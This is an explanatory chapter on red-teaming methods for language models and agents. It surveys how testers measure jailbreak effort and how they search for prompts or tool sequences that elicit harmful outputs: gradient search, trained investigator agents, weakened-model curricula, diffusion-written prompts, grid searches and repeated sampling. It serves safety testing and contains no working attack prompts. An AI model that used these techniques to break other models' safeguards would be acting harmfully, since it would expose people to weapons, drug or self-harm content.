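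### From ten minutes to seven hours

The time a skilled team needs for its first success is easier to interpret than crowd totals, which mix experts with beginners and successful attempts with hopeless ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But for requests related to biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

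In the recorded talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. He also said that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributes the improvement to companies' work to protect a particular subset of requests.

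A single number of hours for a model would hide this difference. If a tester measured only biological misuse, the model would look about 30 times more resistant than it is to other harmful requests. Testers therefore need to record effort separately for each category, as they do with search results.

### Discovery curves

Hours also can't describe a test in which some attacks succeed immediately, some succeed late and others never succeed. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from medical statistics, where researchers follow patients until an event occurs or the study ends. Here, harmful tasks for AI agents take the place of patients. A planning model writes a strategy that divides the task into steps, and a second model prompts the target agent to carry them out. The attack succeeds if the agent completes every step. Each task gets up to ten strategies,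 with up to ten turns of conversation per strategy.

Let S be the number of the first strategy that succeeds on a task. The *discovery curve* is

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s)

which is the share of tasks that have fallen by strategy s. Its last value is the ordinary attack success rate for the full budget. *Restricted mean jailbreak discovery* (RMJD) adds up the curve over a budget of m strategies:

RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(m)

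It ranges from 0, if no strategy succeeds on any task, to m, if the first strategy succeeds on every task. The table shows four hypothetical models, each tested on ten tasks with five strategies.

| Model | Dis(1) | Dis(2) | Dis(3) | Dis(4) | Dis(5) | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
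| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Models A and B have the same attack success rate, 60%, but the first strategy succeeds against A on six tasks, while B usually withstands more strategies. If the tester stops each task at its first success, the tester uses an average of 2.6 strategies per task on A and 4.0 on B. RMJD captures this difference. But it gives C and D the same score, even though an attacker with five strategies succeeds on two tasks against C and five against D. The whole curve is therefore more informative than either attack success rate or RMJD. RMJD values are also comparable only for the same budget.

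If the attacker uses the whole budget without succeeding on a task, that task is *censored*. The tester knows that S is greater than five but not whether it is six, 6,000 or infinite. In the example, B's curve is still rising when the budget runs out, so a sixth strategy might well have succeeded on another task. A flat end like C's is more reassuring, though the attacker may have run out of new ideas.

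Talokar and colleagues tested five models from late 2025 on 44 harmful behaviours, each in four wordings. Qwen3-Next was the least resistant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most, and the models ranked in the same order at every number of strategies tested. They also graded how much of each harmful task the agent carried out. On this measure, Qwen3-Next scored 67.8% after five strategies and 72.7% after ten, so doubling the number of strategies added fairly little.

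The language used also affected how much effort an attack took, but not in a consistent direction. Against Gemini 3 Flash, each new strategy was more likely to bring the first success in Urdu than in English (1.18 to 2.08 times the rate, a 95% interval). Against Qwen3-Next, it was less likely to do so in Telugu than in English (0.44 to 0.74 times). Testers looking for a gap like the one in the Portuguese example therefore cannot assume that models are easier to attack in rarer languages.

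A discovery curve, like Jailbreak-Zero's coverage score, depends on the attacker as well as the target. In a smaller test against Qwen3-Next, Talokar and colleagues changed only the planning model. The average score was 70.2% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the strategies and 58.8% when the weaker Qwen3.5-27B did. A curve measured with last year's attacker will therefore make a model look safer than it is against current attackers.

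## How does one search for an input that produces a chosen completion?

Some input probably leads to a given harmful completion, but nobody can find it by trying every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of exactly ten tokens. A search therefore needs a signal that shows which prompts are getting closer to the target. The signal may come from the model's gradients, the probabilities it assigns to texts, or a judge's scores. These require different levels of access and fail in different ways.

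### Changing one token at a time

An early method, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), searches for the prompt and the harmful output together. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, look for a prompt x and an output o that maximise

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x)

The tester chooses φ to describe the behaviour. It might be high when x is harmless and o is toxic, or 1 when o is a particular name and 0 otherwise. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards prompts that make the output likely. If the model gives o a probability above one half, each token of o must be more likely than any alternative, so a model that always picks the most likely token will write o.

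ARCA changes one token at a time, in either the prompt or the output, and keeps the others fixed. To find the best replacement exactly, it would have to run the model once for every token in the vocabulary. It uses a cheaper ranking instead. For a candidate token v at some position in the output, the log-probability of the whole output splits into two parts:

- the log-probability of the output up to and including v, which a single run of the model gives exactly for every candidate at once
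- the log-probability of the tokens after v, which ARCA estimates together with φ

The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the objective as linear near a known point. ARCA calculates the gradient at a known token and multiplies it by the candidate's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the model. Earlier methods took the gradient only at the current token, but a linear estimate gets worse with distance, so ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens. It then calculates the true objective for the highest-ranked candidates and keeps the best one.

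The exact part matters most for the last output token. No tokens follow it, so the gradient of the log-probability there is zero, and a method that relies only on gradients gives no information about whether the prompt makes that token likely.

Jones and colleagues tested ARCA on GPT-2 (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) with toxic comments of one, two and three tokens. The prompt could not share any token with the comment, which ruled out copying. ARCA nearly always beat two earlier optimisers, but success rates fell as the comments got longer, and at three tokens every method failed more than half the time. When the target completion was a US senator's name, ARCA's average success rate was 72% on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J.

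Some of the three-token comments may have been unreachable, so Jones and colleagues also calculated success rates over only the comments that at least one run of any optimiser had reached. On GPT-2, ARCA's rate for three tokens was then 58%, compared with 29% and 4% for the other two methods. This adjustment is generous, though, because it also excludes reachable comments that all three methods missed.

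Searching over the output as well as the prompt helps when the tester knows what kind of output they want but not its wording. When the task was to find a harmless prompt that produces any toxic output, ARCA succeeded reliably and the better of the earlier optimisers never did. When φ used a neural toxicity classifier, however, ARCA found texts that the classifier wrongly rated as toxic, so the team replaced the classifier with a simpler word-by-word score.

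ARCA needs the model's gradients, which companies do not offer for closed models, and many of its prompts are gibberish. Of 100 ARCA prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments, about 20 also drew toxic text from the larger GPT-3. Newer optimisers are much stronger, and AI agents now design some of them. In *Claudini*, agents such as Claude Code built on more than 30 earlier methods to develop one that succeeded on up to 80% of weapons-related queries against a safety model from OpenAI, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

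### Training an investigator

ARCA starts again from random tokens for every new target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead train a second language model, the *investigator*, to read a desired response y and write a prompt x that should produce it. Once trained, the investigator can write a prompt for a new response in seconds.

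The investigator's main objective is the average of log p(y | x), where p is the target model's probability of the response y given the prompt x. Two other terms reward variety among the prompts and penalise gibberish. If all three terms have equal weight, the ideal investigator would draw prompts in proportion to p(x) × p(y | x). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to the probability that x came before y, if prompts occurred as often as the target model predicts.

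Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, but getting a response to a given prompt takes one run of the model. Li and colleagues therefore start by collecting ordinary prompts, recording the target's responses, and training the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. In one experiment they used a million such pairs. This teaches the investigator to write about the right subject, but its prompts often fail to produce the exact response.

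The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on comparisons. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response. For each pair of prompts, the one that gives y a higher log p(y | x) is the winner, w, and the other is the loser, l. The training then maximises

log σ( β log [new(w | y) / old(w | y)] − β log [new(l | y) / old(l | y)] )

Here "old" and "new" are the investigator's probabilities before and after the update, σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the investigator may move from its old probabilities. The value rises when the update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. This method requires only the target's token probabilities, not its gradients.

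DPO tends to settle on one trick. In these experiments, it was often to ask the model to repeat the response, which shows only that the model can copy. Li and colleagues therefore train a series of investigators, each with a penalty on prompts that the earlier ones would have written. In round i, the reward is

log p(y | x) − λ log P(x | y)

where P is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. They show that this amounts to Frank-Wolfe optimisation, a standard method that improves a mixture by adding one component at a time.

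Suppose λ is 0.5. A copying prompt has a log p(y | x) of −1, and its log P(x | y) is −10 because earlier investigators wrote many prompts like it. A new kind of prompt has a log p(y | x) of −3 and a log P(x | y) of −40. The copying prompt scores −1 + 5 = 4, and the new one scores −3 + 20 = 17, although it is about seven times less likely to produce the response.

The team checked the whole procedure on 4,096 passages that Llama 3.1 8B had written after known prompts, which is a good control because every passage is certainly reachable. DPO raised the average log-probability score from −1.23 to −0.92 but cut the entropy, a measure of variety, from 0.90 to 0.40. The mixture from four Frank-Wolfe rounds had an entropy of 1.43. Its average score of −1.15 was lower than DPO's, but its best prompt for each passage scored higher on average (−0.53 compared with −0.62), so the mixture is preferable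 for someone who needs only one witness.

For harmful outputs, Li and colleagues used AdvBench, an older benchmark of harmful strings and harmful requests. A string counts as elicited only if the model writes it exactly. For a request, the investigator tries to elicit the opening of a compliant answer, and a judge based on GPT-4 decides whether the full answer is harmful. The team trained the investigator against Llama 3.1 8B, generated 25 prompts for each target, and then tried the same approach on models not used in the training.

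| Model under test | Exact strings (574) | Requests (50) | Requests, with no real users' chats in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, as a system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, as a user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The last column comes from an investigator whose first training stage used synthetic conversations. The other investigator learned from WildChat, which includes real users' jailbreak attempts. The investigator trained on synthetic conversations did just as well against the model it had practiced attacking, but had almost no success against the closed models. Much of the transfer may therefore come from tricks that people had already written down. The team also reports that the judge gives some false positives.

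### From a written criterion to a prompt

Testers rarely care about one exact string, so they can define the outputs they are looking for with a *rubric*, which is a question paired with a desired answer. For example, the question might be "Does the response support a certain false belief?" and the desired answer "yes". A verifier model then estimates the probability of that answer for a given response.

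Li and colleagues use two stages to find prompts whose responses satisfy a rubric. They first train one model to write responses that the verifier is likely to accept, using the same sequence of supervised training, DPO and Frank-Wolfe rounds. The investigator then treats each of those responses as a string and searches for a prompt that produces it. Going straight from the rubric to a prompt gave significantly worse results. However, if the target would satisfy the rubric only in words that the first model never writes, the investigator will search for prompts that produce the wrong strings.

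To elicit hallucinations, the team turned incorrect answers from TruthfulQA into 3,600 rubrics. The full method produced a response that met the rubric in 85.2% of cases within 25 attempts, and pooling 75 attempts from three rounds raised this to 93%. But an investigator with only supervised training reached 81.7% in 25 attempts, so the later stages added fairly little. On 3,804 rubrics for disturbed behaviour, drawn from a manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the full method reached 80.7% and supervised training alone reached 75.5%. Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and verifier, and a model that gets a fact wrong is unreliable at judging whether a text supports the same misconception.

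These results give an unusually direct coverage score. The list describes 3,600 outputs, and for about 85% of them the search found an input that appears to produce the output. It is unknown what the remaining 15% are like.

### A learning signal before the first success

When thousands of prompts all get refusals and score zero, the judge's score gives an investigator that learns from it no basis for choosing among them. In 2025, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, introduced the *propensity bound* (PRBO) to address this problem. It builds on importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating rare events.

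Let p(y | x) be the target's probability of a response and h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. To estimate the chance of harm, a tester could draw responses from p and count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead draws them from a *proposal* model q that misbehaves more readily, and corrects for the difference:

Pr(harm) = average, over y drawn from q, of h(y) × p(y | x) / q(y | x)

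If the chance of harm is one in a million under the target p and one in ten under the proposal q, about a tenth of the draws from q are harmful, and each gets a weight of about 1/100,000. The weighted average is still one in a million, but the tester sees a harmful response about every ten draws on average instead of every million. The proposal must be able to produce every harmful response that the target can, or the estimate will miss some of them.

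PRBO replaces h with a graded score S(x, y), which is 0 for a response that fully meets the rubric and negative for anything less. The quantity exp(λS) is then 1 for a perfect response and close to 0 for a poor one. Importance sampling gives its average under the target:

average over p of exp(λS) = average over q of exp(λS) × p(y | x) / q(y | x)

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

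log [average over p of exp(λS)] ≥ average over q of [λS + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

The right-hand side is the propensity bound. During training, the investigator's reward for a prompt is the expression in the last brackets, calculated for one response drawn from q.

An example shows why this works before any prompt has succeeded. Suppose the proposal model answers prompt A with a fully harmful response, so S = 0, and that log q is −20 and log p is −60. The reward is then −40. For prompt B, an equally harmful response has the same log q but a log p of −45, so the reward is −25. The target would refuse both prompts every time, and a judge who saw only the refusals would score them equally. But B is the better starting point because it makes the harmful response about three million times more likely (e^15), and B's higher reward reflects this.

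The bound is tight only if q generates the harmful responses that the target would generate. A high value guarantees a minimum for the average of exp(λS) under the target (at least 1 in 22,000 if the bound is −10), but a low value may just mean that q was badly chosen. PRBO also needs the target's token probabilities, so it does not work on a service that returns only text.

According to Transluce's summary on *3b1b Talent*, a page on the website of the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown, the lab used PRBO to train investigators against open models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators had to write realistic prompts, and they found ordinary-seeming messages that led models to encourage self-harm. These messages are more worrying than the strange prompts that ARCA finds, because a user could trigger the harmful reply by accident.

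*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that any method for finding bad inputs can also be used to estimate how often they occur, if the tester can compute the ratio of probabilities. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue that safe deployment depends on how often a failure might happen rather than whether it can. They estimate the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by sampling from a copy of the model with altered weights.

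### Practising on weaker versions of the target

Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, deal with the missing signal in a simpler way. They fine-tune a copy of the target so that it rarely refuses, and record the change in its weights, ΔW. Adding only part of this change to the original weights W gives versions in between:

W + α × ΔW, with α falling from 1 to 0

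The investigator starts against the most compliant version, at α = 1. When its average score from the judge reaches a set level, it moves to a slightly more resistant version, and it continues this way until it reaches the original model at α = 0. The steps have to be small. With only two, all three training runs reached the original model and then failed.

The targets were two open models, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, and the behaviours were instructions for making drugs, explosives and chemical weapons. The team compared the curriculum with PRBO and with direct training against the original target. For each target, they first trained a separate investigator on each of four behaviours, which they chose because thousands of earlier attempts had all failed. They then trained one investigator on eight behaviours and tested it on 39 others. The table gives the share of single attempts that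 met every criterion in the rubric, averaged over behaviours.

| Training | Target | Direct | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hard behaviour at a time | Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| One hard behaviour at a time | gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 45% |
| Eight together, tested on 39 others | Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 60% | 44% |
| Eight together, tested on 39 others | gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 63% | 54% |

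PRBO does worst or nearly worst on single behaviours but best on several together. This surprised Burzyński and colleagues, who found that in many of the failed runs the investigator, itself a safety-trained model, was still refusing to write attack prompts at the end of training. Removing its refusals beforehand helped in only one of three runs. Training on several behaviours may act as another kind of curriculum, in which the investigator learns skills from the easy ones that it needs for the hard ones.

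PRBO was also very sensitive to its settings. The team tried 17 combinations of settings on one nerve agent. One succeeded in 19.9% of attempts, another in 0.8%, and the other 15 never did. Retuning PRBO for each behaviour might have narrowed the gap on single behaviours.

A tester who ran only PRBO on gpt-oss-120b, one behaviour at a time, would have found nothing for four dangerous behaviours. Three of the four would also have looked safe under direct training. With the curriculum, single attempts succeeded between 26% and 61% of the time, depending on the behaviour. Each training run cost about $50, so the earlier methods did not fail because the task was very difficult.

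The curriculum requires access to the target's weights. gpt-oss-120b judged the responses and was also one of the targets. Other judge models agreed with one another in 78% to 90% of cases. The chosen behaviours also omit one nerve agent, because even the weakened Gemma model did not give good instructions for it. A search that works by overcoming refusals cannot elicit information the model lacks, but it helps distinguish a model that refuses from one that lacks the information.

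### Filling in the prompt around a fixed response

Most language models write from left to right, so they can continue a prompt but cannot easily work back from a response. *Diffusion language models* start with blanks or noise and fill in the whole text over several passes. They learn which prompts and responses occur together. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses such a model to turn the search into ordinary text generation. The tester writes the response they want and leaves the prompt blank. The method restores the chosen response at every pass, so only the prompt can change. By the last pass, the model has written a prompt that plausibly precedes that response.

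The diffusion model needs no special training and no access to the target. The tester sends its prompts to the target and a judge scores the answers. If a share α of the prompts would succeed, the chance that at least one of N prompts does so is

1 − (1 − α)^N

With α = 2%, 100 prompts have an 87% chance of containing a success. With α = 0.1%, the chance is under 10%.

*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* argues that α should be large enough if both the diffusion model and the target stay close to some common reference distribution, such as the text of the internet. Safety training is meant to move the target away from that distribution on exactly these prompts, but the paper points out that the reference can be the safety-trained target itself. The target then meets its condition automatically, but the argument shows only that the method works if the diffusion model happens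 to write prompts that work, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The method succeeded on every request against three ordinary open models. Against three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training to resist attacks, it succeeded on 98%, 100% and 88% of requests. An attack that makes many random small changes to a prompt succeeded on 6%, 77% and 2%, and a well-known gradient method succeeded on at most 20% for any of the three. Models that seem robust may have learned to resist the odd-looking prompts of earlier attacks but still be vulnerable to natural-sounding ones.

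The judge scores whatever the target wrote for harm, so a search can succeed even if the target did not write the chosen response. The chosen response only guides the search, but the tester has to supply a plausible one first, which is easy for an insult but harder for specialised instructions.

### Filling a grid

The methods so far aim at one target at a time. A grid-filling search looks for many different failures in a single run. It adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides possible solutions into cells and keeps the best one found for each. Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied this to prompts, with risk categories along one side of the grid and attack styles along the other. The search picks a stored prompt, chooses a cell, and has a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. If a judge prefers the new prompt's result to that of the prompt already in the cell, the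 new prompt replaces it.

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. The judge estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and the method adds every prompt that scores above 0.6 and differs enough from the other candidates. Because each prompt has its own score, the judge no longer needs to compare prompts in pairs, which saves much time as the cells fill up. The method needs only the target's text responses.

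Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected about 10,400 prompts and Rainbow Teaming collected 100, mostly because RainbowPlus lets each cell hold more prompts. A fairer comparison takes one prompt from each cell. On one set of starting prompts, this gave attack success rates of 95.6% for RainbowPlus and 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. On HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% over 12 models, 3.9 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods, in about a ninth of the time. In the comparison with Rainbow Teaming, the judges that guided the search and scored the results were two sizes of the same Llama Guard classifier, so they probably share some mistakes.

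Like Iyer and colleagues' matrix of published attacks, the grid mixes outcomes with methods, and only its rows, one for each kind of harm, count towards output-based coverage. In a grid with ten kinds of harm and ten styles of prompt, a search that uses one style on every kind of harm fills one column, which is 10% of the cells, and reaches all ten kinds. A search that fills one row also fills 10% of the cells but reaches only one kind of harm.

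Even the rows are less reliable than they look, because Dang and colleagues file each prompt under the category that the rewriting model was told to aim for, and the judge decides only whether the response is safe. If a prompt meant to elicit fraud advice produces hate speech, the search records a success for fraud. Jailbreak-Zero avoids this problem by checking each response against the relevant policy. Making the same small change to the judge in grid-filling searches would make their results much more useful for measuring coverage.

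### Walking back from harmful actions

An agent's actions can be harmless individually but harmful together, just as answers can. For example, an agent carrying out an innocent request might look up a contact, open a shared folder, export a file and email it, and so send an internal report to a client. A search for such failures has to find both a sequence of tools and a situation in which using them does damage.

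*X-AgentRed* works backward from the harm. Its simulated environment has 914 tools in 30 services, such as email, calendars and payments. For every tool, a language model lists the conditions for using it, its effects and the harms it could contribute to. For example, a file-sharing tool requires an existing document and an account with permission to share it. Using the tool gives someone access to the document, which could lead to a leak. The method draws an arrow from one tool to another whenever an effect of the first can meet a condition of the second, which produced 29,367 arrows.

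The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Choose one of ten categories of harm, such as data loss or unauthorised access, and a tool that could cause it.
2. Pick at random a tool with an arrow leading to that one, and repeat until the path reaches its maximum length.
3. Reverse the path, so that it ends with the harm.
4. Have a language model write a scenario with a harmless user request and a starting situation in which the path could go wrong.
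5. Run the scenario on the target agent, and have two judge models decide whether harm occurred.

After a success, the method swaps some of the less important tools for their neighbours in the graph to find variations. After a failure, it looks for the step where the agent got stuck, corrects the conditions for that tool and rebuilds the earlier part of the path. Variations on successful paths caused harm in 27.7% of cases, new random paths in 18.0%, and repaired paths in 15.5%.

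The comparison covered two methods in which a language model does more of the planning. STAC builds chains of harmless-looking tool calls, and TRACE divides a harmful task into subtasks. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents, and the table gives the averages.

| Method | Scenarios that caused harm | Tools used at least once | Tool calls per scenario | Model calls to prepare a scenario |
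|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 2.7% | 23.7% | 3.3 | 103 |
| STAC | 10.5% | 13.9% | 7.8 | 55 |
| X-AgentRed | 19.2% | 41.5% | 23.2 | 22 |

X-AgentRed's rate ranged from 7.6% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 31.6% on GLM-5.2. It used more of the tools, probably because a random walk doesn't favor familiar combinations, whereas a language model tends to suggest them. Its scenarios also involved about three times as many tool calls as STAC's, which gives an agent more chances to go wrong and makes more tools count as used.

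A scenario counted as harmful only if both judges rated it harmful. Accepting either judge's verdict would have raised these rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the agent. The environment is a simulation in which a language model invents the tools' responses, and each configuration was run only once.

Of these methods, this one comes closest to starting from a list of harmful outcomes, but the graph limits what it can find. If the language model omits a harm that a tool could cause, no walk toward that harm will begin at that tool, and if it omits an arrow, no path will use it. Each tool has about 32 arrows leading to it, so there are around 35 billion eight-step paths to a typical tool, but the search tried only 250 scenarios per agent.

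### Choosing the target

The meaning of a search result depends on whether the target is an exact string, a rubric or a category. An exact string needs no judge, so a success is indisputable, but a tester learns very little about a category of harm from failing to elicit one string. When the target is a category, any wording that belongs to it counts as a success, but a judge must decide whether each output belongs. Rubrics fall between the two, and a tester can make them as narrow as the policy requires.

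None of these searches shows by itself how much it missed. The two-stage rubric method might fail on an entry because the model cannot produce the response or because the investigator is weak. A tester can tell these apart using completions with a known prompt, as in the test on 4,096 passages, or behaviours deliberately planted in the model.

| | Exact string | Rubric | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
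| Sign of success | The model writes the string | A verifier model says that the response meets the criterion | A judge says that the response or action is harmful |
| Methods | ARCA, and investigators trained on strings | Two-stage investigators, PRBO, curriculum of models | Grid-filling search, X-AgentRed |
| Access to the target | Gradients for ARCA, token probabilities for investigators | Token probabilities, or the weights for the curriculum | Text for grids, tool use in a test environment for agents |
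| Example result | Li and colleagues: 98.8% of 574 harmful strings from Llama 3.1 8B | Li and colleagues: 85.2% of 3,600 false beliefs from the same model | *X-AgentRed*: harm in 19.2% of scenarios over four agents |
| Risk of a false success | Very low, though the prompt may simply ask for a copy | Moderate, especially if the target is also the verifier | High if the judge does not check which category the response belongs to |
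| What a failed search may have missed | Every other wording of the same harm | Responses that meet the criterion in unexpected ways | Whole subtypes of harm that the search never tried |

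## What is gained by sampling many responses to the same prompt?

The searches described so far change the prompt until the target model produces a chosen kind of completion. A tester can also send the same prompt repeatedly, because a model whose words are sampled partly at random may refuse 99 times and comply the next time. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) calls this *output-space search* and calls the search for better prompts *input-space search*.

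Output-space search keeps the prompt fixed and varies the response. It therefore starts from a list of prompts, as an ordinary benchmark does, and misses any category of harmful completion that the prompts miss. Output-based testing instead fixes a category of harmful completion and varies the input. *Output-Space Search* (Materzok, 2026) uses the term in a sense unrelated to safety, for steering a model towards a chosen point in a three-dimensional map of possible outputs, for example to get more varied stories.

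Output-based testing still needs repeated sampling to check whether an input meets the threshold p. A single harmful completion shows only that its probability is above zero, so the tester has to run the same input many times to estimate that probability.

### One response, a hundred or a thousand

Let ρ be the probability that one response to a fixed prompt is harmful. The response is then safe with probability 1 − ρ. If the tester starts a new conversation each time, the responses are independent, and all N of them are safe with probability (1 − ρ)^N. The chance of at least one harmful response is therefore

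1 − (1 − ρ)^N

If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful response each time it is sampled (ρ = 0.001), the chance of seeing at least one harmful response is 0.1% with one sample, about 10% with 100 and about 63% with 1,000. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 samples.

If a benchmark has 300 prompts, each with ρ = 0.001, and takes one response per prompt, the model has a 74% chance of a perfect score. If users send such prompts 100,000 times a day, the same model will give about 100 harmful responses daily. Testers who set the randomness to zero learn nothing about the other responses the model could have given, however likely.

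*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this effect on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With randomness off, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them. With it on, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 attempts each. The share rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo 3 7B. Sampling also changed the ranking of models: Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B at first but less safe after 1,000 responses per request.

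Some of this rise may come from the judge, since a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe responses would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 50 unchanged requests from Llama 2 7B, which had given no harmful answers when asked once. The success rate was 100% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, 50% by a language model with a rubric, and about 42% by one person's informal reading. The lower figures are more believable, and they still show that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

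The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a tester cannot put a benchmark's average failure rate into it. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in long conversations with a simulated user. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of test configurations in one run and in 8% at least once in five runs. If every configuration had a 3% chance of failure, about 14% would have failed at least once in five runs. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 23% to 42%, whereas equal chances would have given 73%. Failures therefore seem concentrated in certain configurations, which fail repeatedly while others rarely or never do. The simulated user adapts to the agent's replies, so these runs do not repeat exactly the same prompts.

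The number of responses a benchmark should sample per prompt depends on the failures it is meant to find. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts and recommends at least three. Three responses help with prompts to which a model often gives both safe and unsafe responses, but they have only a 0.3% chance of revealing a failure with ρ = 0.001. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents, counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are free of violations. An agent with a 10% chance of a violation on each attempt would still pass 59% of the tasks.

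### Searching the tree of possible responses

Most randomly sampled responses are near-identical refusals. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic search. They define the *jailbreak oracle problem* as determining whether, for a given model, prompt, judge and decoding strategy (the rule for picking each token), there is a harmful response with a probability above a threshold.

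Because longer texts are less likely, Lin and colleagues adjust the threshold for length:

τ(n) = ε × Ln

Ln is the average probability of the first n tokens of the model's ordinary responses, estimated from harmless prompts. The tester chooses ε. With L20 = 10^-6 and ε = 10^-4, a harmful response of 20 tokens counts if its probability is at least ε × L20 = 10^-10.

In the example, a response exactly at the threshold would appear once in 10 billion responses, so Lin and colleagues' description of ε = 10^-4 as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 responses is misleading. The threshold also applies to each response separately. If a model had 100 million different harmful responses with a probability of 10^-11 each, all would be below the threshold, but together they would give ρ = 0.001. A "no" to the oracle problem therefore limits the probability of each harmful response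 but not ρ.

Their program, BOA, searches for such a response in four steps.

1. Sample ten responses in the ordinary way, and stop if one is harmful and likely enough.
2. If none is, treat the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Take the most promising partial response, extend it with each token that the decoding strategy allows, and drop any extension that is too unlikely.
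3. Generate up to ten continuations of each extension, have a judge rate how close they come to a harmful answer, and use the average rating as the extension's priority.
4. Return to the partial response with the highest priority, and continue until a harmful response appears, no candidates remain or ten minutes have passed.

For the first 20 tokens of a continuation, BOA gives every allowed token an equal chance. Safety-trained models tend to put most of their probability on openings that lead to refusals, so following the model's probabilities from the start would mostly produce more refusals. After the first 20 tokens, BOA follows the model's probabilities to keep the text coherent.

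BOA checks whether a prompt has a harmful response above the threshold, and finding one settles the question. If BOA runs out of candidates, it has found none for that prompt, judge and decoding strategy. If it runs out of time, the question remains open, and this happened often. Of 128 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful response for 31, timed out on 89 and finished the search without finding one for 8. For the 70B version, it found a harmful response for 17, timed out on 53 and finished without finding one for 58.

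The table gives the share of prompts for which each method found a harmful response, with ε = 10^-4. Ordinary sampling processed as many tokens as BOA.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
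| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

BOA doubled the rate for Llama 3.1 8B but added only two to four percentage points for most other models. Lin and colleagues chose their judge model because it led to the most discoveries, but this criterion could also favour a judge with many false alarms.

The decoding strategy mattered much more than the search method. Llama 3.1 normally uses *top-p* sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. If p is 0.9 and the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.95, no other token remains. *Top-k* sampling always keeps k tokens, however unlikely they are. With k at 5, 10 or 20, BOA found harmful responses for more than 90% of the prompts, compared with 24.2% under the default settings. Thirty of the 128 prompts appeared safe under the default settings but not under others. If a developer fixes these settings, it is reasonable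 to test only the fixed ones, but anyone who downloads the model can change them.

Different settings may also explain why published results for the same model seem to conflict. BOA found harmful responses from Llama 2 7B for 7% of prompts, while Hajra and colleagues found them for 73% to 97%, depending on the benchmark. Hajra and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per prompt at a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely) and without a top-p cut-off. They also used different prompts and a different judge.

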